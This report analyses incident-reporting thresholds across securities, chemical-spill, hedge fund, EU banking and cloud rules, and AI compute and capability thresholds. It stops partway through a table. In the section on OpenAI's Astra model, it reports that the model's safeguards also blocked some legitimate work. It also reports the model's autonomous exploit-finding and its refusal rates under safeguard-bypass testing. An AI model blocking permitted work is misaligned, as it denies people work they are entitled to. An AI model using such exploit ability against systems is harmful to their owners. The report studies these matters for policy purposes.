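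The SEC expected investors to lose nothing material, because the typical costs were a tiny share of company assets. This relative test does not address the agency's earlier point that a fine matters as a sign of lawbreaking. A company that repeatedly pays $800,000 fines may have a serious compliance problem even if it earns that much in a few minutes. Some commenters also asked the SEC to index the new figures to inflation, but it declined, so their real value will fall as the old one's did.

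### Chemical spills

Item 103 applies only when a government is already bringing or preparing a case, so the disclosure cannot alert a government to a problem. By contrast, a company reporting a spill informs the government of an event that officials may not know about.

CERCLA, the 1980 law usually called Superfund, requires the person in charge of a plant or ship to call the National Response Center, a federal hotline run by the Coast Guard, as soon as they know that the amount of a chemical released within a 24-hour period has reached its "reportable quantity". The EPA's enforcement policy gives them about 15 minutes to make the call.

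About 800 substances have a reportable quantity, at one of five levels:

| Reportable quantity | Example |
|---|---|
| 1 pound | PCBs, once common in electrical equipment |
| 10 pounds | Chlorine |
| 100 pounds | Ammonia |
| 1,000 pounds | Sulfuric acid |
| 5,000 pounds | Acetone |

The EPA sets the level by examining how poisonous a substance is to mammals and aquatic life, whether it burns or reacts violently, and whether long exposure causes cancer or other illness. It assigns a level for each property and starts from the lowest. It may then go up one level if the substance breaks down quickly into something less harmful. Congress gave most listed substances a default of 1 pound until the EPA chose another figure, so a delay at the agency led to more reports.

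A company must report a chemical release when the amount released in 24 hours equals or exceeds the substance's reportable quantity, regardless of the company's size or the harm done by the release.

Suppose a valve at a water treatment plant starts leaking chlorine at 6:00 a.m., at 3 pounds an hour. A worker finds the leak at 9:00, when 9 pounds have escaped. If the worker closes the valve at 9:10, the total is 9.5 pounds and the plant does not have to report the leak. If the leak continues, the total reaches the reportable quantity of 10 pounds at 9:20 and the plant must report the leak, even though nobody may know yet whether the wind is carrying the gas toward a school or an empty field. The plant's report lets officials decide whether to respond while they can still prevent injuries. The reportable quantity is an absolute threshold that also works as a precursor trigger.

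The alternative is to let the company predict the harm, which failed in West Virginia in 1985. Gas containing a pesticide ingredient escaped from a Union Carbide plant, eight months after a leak at a subsidiary's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. According to MapCruzin, an environmental information website, Union Carbide's officials did not notify the local authorities because they believed the gas would stay within the plant's boundaries. In 1986 Congress required plants to report such releases to state and local emergency officials as well as to the national hotline.

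A rule that required reports only when a toxic release killed someone would have missed almost all releases. In 1985 the EPA counted more than 6,900 toxic releases over the previous five years, with 135 deaths. Even if each death came from a different release, at least 98% of the releases killed nobody.

The system has its own gaps, starting with chemicals that nobody thought to list. In January 2014, about 10,000 gallons of MCHM, a chemical used to wash coal, leaked from a storage tank in West Virginia and contaminated the tap water of some 300,000 people. MCHM was not on the Superfund list, so it had no reportable quantity. CERCLA also exempts petroleum, which falls under other rules, and releases that a federal permit allows.

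Large companies keep one advantage, because the reporting threshold applies to each site separately. A company with 100 plants could release 9 pounds of chlorine at every one of them on the same day, 900 pounds in all, without having to report it. But it would have to report a single 900-pound release, however large the company grew.

### Do companies comply?

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has disclosed everything it should, because they cannot see its records. GAO's *Environmental Disclosure* (2004) found 27 studies of environmental disclosure and excluded 12 as irrelevant or badly flawed. Nine of the remaining 15 examined whether companies had disclosed enough, and most concluded that the companies had not. GAO could not confirm that conclusion, because the researchers had relied on their own interpretations of the rules or expected information that the SEC did not require.

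The fixed sum in Item 103 should be easier to check. The EPA knows which companies it has fined and how much, so a researcher can look for those fines in the companies' filings. Studies that did this have reported very low compliance, but the best-known result is unreliable.

CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reports that a 1998 EPA study found that 74% of companies failed to disclose their environmental liabilities. Pfund (2004), in *Corporate Environmental Accountability*, repeated the figure as evidence that most of the companies surveyed openly violated the rules. The figure appears to come from one of two studies that the EPA sponsored but never published. According to GAO, EPA officials tried to verify one study's results and found many cases in which companies had disclosed information that the contractor had marked as missing. Some had disclosed it before the period that the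 contractor searched, and the contractor's search terms had missed other disclosures. GAO excluded both studies from its own analysis.

Andrea Romi, an accounting researcher, later reached a similar figure. She examined penalties the EPA imposed over about ten years starting in 1996, excluding Superfund cleanups. Of 309 companies with penalties above the threshold, 72% had not disclosed them, according to CFO. In the University of Arkansas's *Accounting Study Reveals Firms' Failure to Disclose Environmental Sanctions*, Romi called this a direct and intentional violation of federal rules.

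Her numbers do not fully support that conclusion. Disclosure under Item 103 depends on what a company reasonably expected while the case was pending, so a company that expected a $60,000 fine and was fined $150,000 had not necessarily broken the rule. A search of filings can also miss disclosures, as the EPA's contractor found. The true violation rate is therefore probably below 72%. But even if half of the apparent failures had innocent explanations, more than a third of the companies would still have failed to report a fine that the government already knew about.

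Companies had little reason to fear punishment for inadequate environmental disclosure. GAO identified only four SEC enforcement actions over it between 1977 and 2004. None began with a referral from the SEC division that reviews company filings. That division examined between 8% and 20% of annual reports each year from 1999 to 2003. It kept no database of the problems its reviewers found, so it could not tell which were most common.

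Under a 1990 agreement, the EPA sent the SEC enforcement data every quarter so that the agencies could compare records, but the arrangement lapsed. The EPA's data named individual facilities, and SEC reviewers could not readily tell which listed company owned them. Similarly, the SEC's 2020 estimate often missed cases against subsidiaries. This probably makes violations harder to find at large companies, which tend to own more subsidiaries, even when the same fixed threshold applies to every company.

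The EPA also wrote to companies to remind them of their duty under Item 103. A reminder helps a company that did not know the rule, but does little to reduce the incentive to stay silent. Romi found that companies that disclosed their penalties suffered significant stock market losses. The cases themselves may explain part of the difference between these companies and those that stayed silent, since the size of the penalty influenced whether a company disclosed it.

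It is harder to measure how often companies fail to report spills, because no complete list of spills exists to compare with the calls. A company that does not monitor its pipes may also not know that it has released a reportable quantity. Anyone in charge of a plant who knows of a reportable release and fails to call can go to prison for up to three years. If they call, prosecutors cannot use the notification against them in a criminal case, unless they lied.

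## Percentages and fixed numbers in financial and network incident rules

Financial and cybersecurity regulators often want to hear about an incident within hours or days, while they can still respond. American hedge fund managers must report a sudden investment loss only if it reaches a set percentage of the fund's value. European rules for banks and digital services use both percentages and fixed numbers, so a large company can't avoid reporting an incident just because it affected a small share of its customers.

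### Hedge funds: a loss of 20%

Managers of private investment funds file Form PF confidentially with the SEC. Congress called for the form in 2010, after the financial crisis, mainly to help the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators, watch for risks to the whole financial system. Large hedge fund managers originally filed only once a quarter, so regulators could be working from old data during a crisis. The SEC added urgent reports in *Form PF; Event Reporting for Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2023). Since December 11, 2023, these managers have had to report certain events as soon as practicable, and no later than 72 hours afterward.

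The coverage thresholds are absolute. The manager must have at least $1.5 billion in hedge fund assets, and the fund must be worth at least $500 million.

The main event threshold is relative. According to the law firm SRZ (2023), a manager must report when a fund's cumulative return over any ten consecutive business days is -20% or worse. The table shows how large a loss triggers a report at funds of different sizes.

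| Value of the fund | Loss that triggers a report | A 19% loss, which does not |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $100 million | $95 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $950 million |
| $50 billion | $10 billion | $9.5 billion |

The largest fund in the table could lose $9.5 billion in two weeks without reaching the threshold. That is 19 times the entire value of the smallest fund, which must report a loss of $100 million.

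A percentage is a sensible way to tell whether a fund is in trouble. Whether the fund is large or small, investors who have lost a fifth of their money may want the rest back, and lenders may demand more collateral. But Form PF is also meant to protect the financial system, and the damage a failing fund does to markets depends on the dollar value of the assets it has to sell. The SEC takes this into account by requiring reports only from large managers, because they are more likely to endanger the system. But it then measures each loss against the size of the fund, which removes much of the distinction between large and small.

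The ten-day window can also miss steady losses. A $50 billion fund that lost 1.5% every business day would lose about 14% in any ten business days and never reach the threshold. After 21 business days it would have lost about $13.6 billion, and the SEC might not find out until the next quarterly filing. SRZ notes that managers may also carry forward the last price of an asset they don't value daily, so a loss on something that rarely trades can show up late.

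According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2023), a manager that has reported a 20% loss does not have to report again until the fund loses another 20% over a second ten-day period. If the fund lost 15% in the two weeks after the first report, the manager would not have to report that loss.

Some other triggers do not depend on the fund's size. A manager must report if a fund cannot meet a lender's demand for collateral (a margin call), cannot pay investors who ask for their money back, or suffers a serious disruption to its trading or other critical operations. So the manager of a $50 billion fund that lost 15% and then missed a margin call would have to report the missed call. In 2023 the SEC refused to limit the margin call trigger to large defaults, because it might then learn of the trouble too late to help stop it from spreading.

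### The proposed changes to Form PF

The SEC may now remove that trigger. In April, it and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, published *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers* (2026). The proposal would keep the 20% loss threshold but drop the reports on missed margin calls. Managers would also no longer have to report that a fund couldn't pay its investors, unless it suspended withdrawals for more than five consecutive business days. The SEC also asked for comments on whether to abolish the urgent reports.

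The SEC mainly argues that the triggers overlap. A fund that cannot meet a margin call has probably suffered a large loss or a large increase in the collateral it must provide, and managers already report both. Managers also complained that they had to watch continuously for missed margin calls because the trigger has no minimum size.

The argument is reasonable for most funds, but the two triggers the SEC is relying on are both set at 20%. A very large fund with a lot of borrowed money could default after a loss and a collateral increase that are each below 20%, and the default might go unreported. The SEC has received few reports of missed margin calls, so removing the trigger would save little paperwork. It estimates the saving at $8,873 for each report managers no longer file. The larger saving would probably come from not having to monitor for these events.

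The agencies would also raise the coverage threshold for large hedge fund managers from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. Their estimates show how concentrated the industry is:

| | $1.5 billion threshold | $10 billion threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of SEC-registered managers that count as large | 26% | 9% |
| Share of hedge funds they manage | 49% | 34% |
| Share of hedge fund assets they manage | 92% | 81% |

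About two-thirds of the large managers would no longer have to file urgent reports, but the rest would still manage 81% of the assets. Regulators who want fewer reports can therefore raise a coverage threshold and lose fairly little information about the industry as a whole. But raising it does not address the biggest funds, where the 20% threshold lets the largest dollar losses go unreported.

Under the proposal, SEC staff would review every filing and reporting threshold in the form about every five years. Regular reviews might have led to a change in the $10,000 threshold for cash transactions, which has stayed the same since 1972.

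A short list of named events keeps the number of reports down, but the reports are useful only if the events are good warnings. Since December 2023, the SEC has required managers of private equity funds to file quarterly reports about events such as the removal of a fund's general partner, who runs it. The SEC has received only about 176 of these reports a year, but it found that most of them reflected circumstances at one company rather than wider danger, and it now proposes to abolish the reports.

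The 20% threshold was still in force at the end of August 2026. The agencies were considering comments on the April proposal, according to *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026), which delayed a separate set of amendments from 2024 until July 1, 2027. That delay does not suspend the urgent reports.

### Banks: 10% of clients or 100,000

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, payment companies and other financial firms to report major computer failures and cyberattacks to their supervisors. Delegated Regulation 2024/1772, which defines a major incident, has applied since January 17, 2025, according to Bauer Group's *RTS (EU) 2024/1772*.

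An incident meets the rule's client test if it affects more than 10% of the clients using a service or more than 100,000 of them. The table shows how this lower-of rule works for services of different sizes:

| Clients using the service | 10% of clients | Working threshold | Share of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 5 million | 500,000 | 100,000 | 2% |
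| 50 million | 5 million | 100,000 | 0.2% |

For services with more than one million clients, only the fixed number matters. Under the percentage alone, a service with 50 million clients could fail for 4.9 million of them without meeting the test. The percentage is based only on clients of the affected service, so a bank cannot make an incident look smaller by counting customers who use its other services.

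The client test is only part of the definition. The European Commission set thresholds for six criteria, and an incident meets a criterion if it passes any one of the tests listed for it:

| Criterion | Tests |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of clients, or more than 100,000; more than 30% of the financial firms it deals with through the service; more than 10% of the average daily number or value of transactions; any client or firm whose problems would affect the company's business objectives or the market |
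| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients; actual or likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; actual or likely loss of clients with a material effect on the business |
| Duration | More than 24 hours in all, or more than 2 hours of downtime for systems that support critical or important functions |
| Geography | An impact in two or more EU countries |
| Data | Data problems that harm the company's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements; a successful malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss |
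| Cost | More than €100,000, actual or likely |

An incident is major if it affects critical services and meets at least two of the six criteria. A successful malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss is enough without a second criterion.

Suppose a fault locks 150,000 of a bank's 20 million app users out of their accounts for 90 minutes, in one country, at a cost of €60,000. The incident meets the client criterion because of the fixed number, even though it affects only 0.75% of users. If it draws no repeated complaints or press coverage and meets no other criterion, the bank does not have to report it. If the cost rises to €110,000, the incident meets a second criterion and becomes major.

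A large bank will often meet the second criterion easily, although requiring two could in principle let it leave many incidents unreported. The €100,000 includes staff time, lost revenue, compensation and outside advisers, and the bank cannot subtract money it expects to recover. Large banks are also more likely to operate in several countries and to appear in the news. These tests become easier to meet as a company grows, whereas a relative threshold becomes harder to meet.

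Some tests still use only a percentage. A payment company that normally handles €100 billion a day could have a fault affecting €9 billion of payments without reaching the 10% threshold for transaction value. It would probably have to report the fault anyway because of its cost, the delay it caused or the number of clients it affected.

The intrusion rule is a precursor trigger. The Commission included it because a break-in may have serious consequences even if nobody yet knows its effects. A bank must therefore report a malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss, even before it knows what was taken. An equivalent rule for AI developers could require a report whenever an intruder reached the systems that store a model's weights. DORA is less demanding about attacks that have not happened yet, and lets companies choose whether to tell their supervisors about significant cyber threats.

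The EU's financial supervisors changed the rule before it took effect, in response to complaints about the amount of reporting. In ESMA's *Final report on Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2024), they classified an incident as major only if it affected critical services. They also adjusted the thresholds for clients and financial counterparts to reduce the burden.

Gomez and colleagues, who tested reporting criteria on ten AI incidents, consider DORA's thresholds a useful middle ground. A company can measure them, unlike the EU AI Act's "serious harm to a person's health", and they are far lower than the $1 billion damage threshold in California's AI law. The comparison between finance and AI has limits, because a bank can count locked-out customers more easily than an AI developer can trace what people did with a model's answers.

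### Repeated incidents

A company can also stay below a threshold by having many small incidents rather than one large one. Under the SEC's 1982 rule on environmental fines, for example, a company did not have to add similar cases together. DORA closes part of this gap. A financial company must treat smaller incidents as one major incident if they:

- happened at least twice within six months;
- have the same apparent root cause;
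- together meet the definition of a major incident.

Companies must check for such patterns every month, although the Commission exempted the smallest ones.

Suppose a software fault causes three outages of a bank's payment service between January and May. Each affects a different 40,000 of the service's several million clients and costs €40,000. No single outage meets the client or cost threshold, but together they affect 120,000 clients and cost €120,000. That meets both thresholds, so the bank must report the outages as one major incident.

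Most AI laws lack such a rule. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's law measures catastrophic harm by "a single incident", and that the EU AI Act recognizes that harm can spread at scale but does not require developers to look for patterns. In their tests, incidents involving deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users met the criteria for escalation only after the researchers grouped cases by cause. Such a rule would require an AI developer to count together, for example, all cases in which users got past a model's safeguards with the same trick.

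The duty applies to each company separately, so a failure that many companies share can go unreported. Suppose 50 banks use the same AI supplier to check payments, and each bank's payment service has 600,000 clients. The supplier's model fails and blocks payments for 50,000 clients at each bank. That is 8.3% of each bank's clients, so no bank meets the client test, although the failure has affected 2.5 million clients in total. Some banks may have to report for other reasons, such as cost, but the supplier, which is the first to see the whole failure, does not have to report it under this rule.

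### Cloud services: 5% or a fixed number

The EU's NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity duties for companies in important sectors. The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets the incident reporting thresholds for cloud providers, data centers, search engines, social networks and several other digital services. Its financial threshold is €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. For a company with turnover of €100 billion, the threshold is therefore €500,000 rather than €5 billion.

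The regulation also requires a cloud provider to report when it cannot offer its normal service for more than an hour to more than 5% of its EU users or more than one million of them, whichever is smaller. The two thresholds are equal for a service with 20 million EU users. For a service with 50 million, the percentage alone would let a disruption affecting 2.5 million people go unreported, but the fixed number lowers that limit to one million.

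That limit is ten times DORA's limit of 100,000 clients, so the user test for cloud services is weaker for large companies. A disruption affecting 900,000 of the 50 million users would not meet it. But an incident at a cloud provider needs to meet only one of the regulation's criteria, while an incident at a bank usually needs to meet two. If the same disruption could cost the provider more than €500,000, the provider would have to report it for that reason alone.

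One criterion, which has no threshold for money or users, requires a company to report an incident that has led, or could lead, to the theft of its trade secrets. The weights of a model that a developer keeps private would almost certainly qualify, since they are valuable largely because competitors do not have them. A developer of any size covered by the regulation would therefore have to report the theft of such weights even if no one had been hurt, which California's AI law does not require.

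The difference could matter a great deal, because European authorities would hear about the theft while they could still warn others or help find the thief. NIS2 requires a company to give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

### Which AI developers the cloud rule covers

The regulation covers Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon because they sell cloud computing, and Meta because it runs social networks. Its coverage does not depend on whether they develop AI or how much computing power they used to train a model.

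Whether NIS2 covers OpenAI and Anthropic is less certain. The directive defines a cloud service as one that gives customers on-demand remote access to a flexible pool of shared computing resources, and its preamble includes software used over the internet. Businesses that pay to use a model on the developer's servers seem to be buying something close to this. A developer could reply that it sells the model's answers and only uses the computers to produce them. A chatbot that searches the web might also count as a search engine.

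The directive's preamble excludes data centers that a company runs for its own purposes, so a developer would not be covered just for building one to train its models. A developer that used its most capable model only internally and sold no online service might be outside these categories, even if it had the most dangerous model in the world.

Even a developer that NIS2 clearly covers would not have to report every dangerous event, because an incident under the directive must compromise data or services on computer systems. A model could give a customer useful advice on making a biological weapon while every system worked normally. If a model broke into another company's network, that company would have the clearest duty to report, provided the directive covered it too.

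## Compute and capability thresholds for AI models

The EU's cybersecurity rules apply to a company based on the services it sells, regardless of how dangerous its models are. AI laws try to identify the most dangerous models directly. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to do this, while developers' own safety policies rely on tests of what a model can do.

### The European and American compute lines

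The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must assess and reduce the dangers of these models, secure them against attack and report serious incidents. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because this is hard to judge, the Act also presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

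California uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier developer, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The Biden administration used the same number as California in the AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 export rule that the Trump administration abandoned that May.

Compute has two practical advantages, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. They can also estimate it in advance, because they have to reserve the chips. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. This may happen before training starts, which is earlier than any test of the model's abilities could give warning.

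The Commission accepts two methods of estimation. A developer can multiply the number of chips (N) by the time they run in seconds (L), their peak speed (H) and the share of that speed they actually achieve (U):

C = N × L × H × U

For many large language models, the developer can instead use C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data.

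A cluster of 25,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second (roughly that of Nvidia's H100), performs 10^19 operations a second when running at 40% of peak. A training run on this cluster would cross the European threshold after about 12 days and the American threshold after about 116.

The Commission can change the European threshold through a delegated act, a type of regulation that doesn't require a new law. The AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

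Pressure to revise the 10^25 threshold began before the rules took effect. France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*), but by April it had not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The consolidated law of July 27, 2026, still contains 10^25 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Since August 2, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

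California's legislature would have to amend its law to change the American threshold. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition. The legislature also acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

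### What developers have to count

The total depends heavily on which computations a developer includes. The Commission's general rule is to count everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it allows several exceptions:

| Compute used for | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
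| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model that teaches this one | No |
| Training separate reward models that grade this one's answers | No |
| Research that only teaches the developer's staff how to train better | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No |

Developers may choose how to estimate their compute, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used as many as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, without breaking the rules. It must keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission if the total later passes the threshold.

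A developer whose model exceeds the European compute threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission will then compare it with the current leading models, and it does not regard "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level. It won't accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe. The developer of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations would have had a weak case in 2023 and would have a much stronger one now. The threshold for notifying the Commission is therefore absolute, but the Commission judges the developer's argument against a standard that rises as the best models improve.

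### Which models exceed 10^26

Outsiders disagree about which models exceed the American threshold because developers seldom publish training compute figures. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in a list that runs to about mid-2025. It had high-precision estimates for only nine of them and no estimate for eight, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could not rule out that another 22 models were also above 10^25.

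Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26. Epoch puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 with high precision. It estimates 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but calls this figure speculative. It thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model could be above or below 10^26.

When a developer gives too few details about a model, Epoch often estimates the model's compute from its test scores. Epoch checked this method on models with known compute, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to classify models far above or below a threshold, but not models near it.

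A more recent summary by Epoch AI, current in September 2026, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. This brings the number of models with public estimates above 10^26 to three, though the true number is almost certainly higher. Developers can still comply because they know their own totals, but the uncertainty makes it hard for anyone else to notice if they don't.

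### Lines that move with the largest model

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many, and compares fixed thresholds with "frontier-connected" ones, which cover models whose training compute is within a set factor of the largest training run so far. If the largest run used M units of compute and the factor is ten, the threshold is M/10.

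A threshold tied to the largest AI model in the industry differs from the relative thresholds in securities and hedge fund rules, which depend on the size of the reporting company. The largest model is always covered, but smaller and older models can fall below the threshold as it rises.

Kumar and Manning built their forecast in four steps:

1. They projected the total compute available for AI, with median growth of about 4.1 times a year. This was a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
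2. They assumed that developers would spend 40% of it on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models and to research.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest received about 90% of it.
4. They drew models at random from each size range until the compute ran out, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times with different assumptions.

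The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals for 2028:

| Line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by year-end | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, total by year-end | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 (7–35) |

The totals slightly exaggerate the contrast because the first two rows are cumulative and the third is not. The European threshold would cover about 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028, while the moving threshold would cover about 15 every year. A regulator with a fixed staff would find the moving threshold easier to manage.

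The forecast for 10^25 looks reasonable so far. Epoch had found 33 models by about mid-2025, and Kumar and Manning expected 45 by the end of that year. For 10^26, three models have public estimates, against a forecast of 24 by the end of 2026, but so many estimates are missing that this neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. The forecast for the relative threshold is also hard to check. Four models released in the first half of 2025 have estimates within a factor of ten of Grok-3, against a forecast of 14 for the year, but several others from the same months have no estimate.

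Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high scenario. Both forecasts use Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. Kumar and Manning also tested their method mainly on data from 2020 to 2023, which they had used to build it.

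Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the successor to Grok-3, which was released in February 2025, would have used about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026. But in September 2026 the largest known run was only 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Either growth has slowed or the largest runs are no longer public, and a regulator using a moving threshold would have to know which.

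With the largest training run at 5 × 10^26 operations, a threshold of a tenth of that would be 5 × 10^25, which is five times the European threshold and half the American one. If the largest run grew fivefold in a year, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26. A model trained with 10^26 operations would then fall below it, although its capabilities would be unchanged. At that rate of growth, the model that was initially the largest would also fall below the threshold after about 17 months.

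Under a relative threshold, one developer's very large training run could release its competitors from the rules. This may be acceptable if a model is dangerous because it is ahead of everyone else's defenses. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after a better model appears. A regulator could use a relative threshold to decide which models to inspect closely and an absolute one to decide which models' developers must report incidents.

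### What compute misses

Training methods improve, so a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. When Epoch tested its method of estimating compute from scores, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B performed like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but it had taken 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold. Extra compute also does not guarantee a better model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 used more data in its initial training than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

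Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one, creates a wider gap. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. Even if training the teacher model took 5 × 10^26 operations, the developer can leave those out and add only the operations used to generate the answers. If the answers are publicly accessible, it can leave out the operations used to generate them too.

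Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer when someone uses it, which adds nothing to its training compute. Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as o1 from their scores, because the usual relationship between training compute and scores may not hold for them. As developers shift spending from training models to running them, training compute becomes a poorer guide to what the models can do.

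The excluded research can also be large. Transformer reports that the big companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training recipe before they commit to a long run. Two developers could build equally capable models with the same total compute and report very different numbers, because one used more of it to find an efficient method.

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these objections. Kumar and Manning, citing earlier work by Heim and Koessler, describe compute as an initial filter that identifies models for closer scrutiny. On that view, a threshold only has to catch most of the dangerous models without catching thousands of harmless ones, and other tests can correct its mistakes. The EU allows such corrections, since developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models. California's definition does not, so a model below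 10^26 cannot make its developer a frontier developer, however dangerous the model is.

Evading a compute threshold also has drawbacks. A developer that stops training early to stay under the threshold gives up performance, and one that relies on distillation needs a large model to learn from. If it trained that model itself with more than 10^26 operations, it is already a frontier developer in California. These drawbacks are smaller for a company that learns from another company's model, because it avoids most of the expense of training a large model and the compute used for that training doesn't count toward its own total.

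A large teacher model that never leaves the company is a harder case in Europe. The AI Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume that using a model only in-house puts it outside the Act.

The objections are stronger against a law that relies on compute alone to decide which events matter, because compute cannot show when a model has become dangerous. As a coverage threshold, compute only has to bring the leading developers under the law, and 10^26 probably does that.

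### Capability thresholds and the Astra finding

Under a capability threshold, a developer describes a dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it, and commits to stronger safeguards if a model has it. OpenAI first published such a policy, its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each of several kinds of danger.

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

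On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and testing. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had reached only the High level.

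OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company then tested Astra further. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently. These flaws were in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

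Experts also set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control. On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

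OpenAI weighed the test results together to judge whether its model had crossed the threshold, because no single score settled the question. Its definition requires success against "many" systems but does not say how many, and the expert tests it described involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI seems to have been cautious in this case, since it tightened security while it was still unsure. But it wrote the threshold, ran the tests and interpreted the results. A developer in a greater hurry could use the same freedom to decide that its model had not quite crossed the threshold.

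Although Astra crossed the threshold, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk and released the model on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. In tests that tried to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new safeguards could also block legitimate work, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

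The capability threshold still gave the public information that a compute threshold could not. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra are both probably far above 10^25 operations, so a threshold set there would treat them alike. OpenAI's tests distinguished them, and people who defend computer systems had almost four weeks' notice before the release. In this respect a capability threshold resembles a precursor trigger.

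### Clauses that depend on competitors

Some developers have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined these clauses for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit. Thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and at least six of the frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to the risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Developers revise their frameworks often, so the table gives the date of each version:

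| Developer | How other models affect its decisions |
|---|---|
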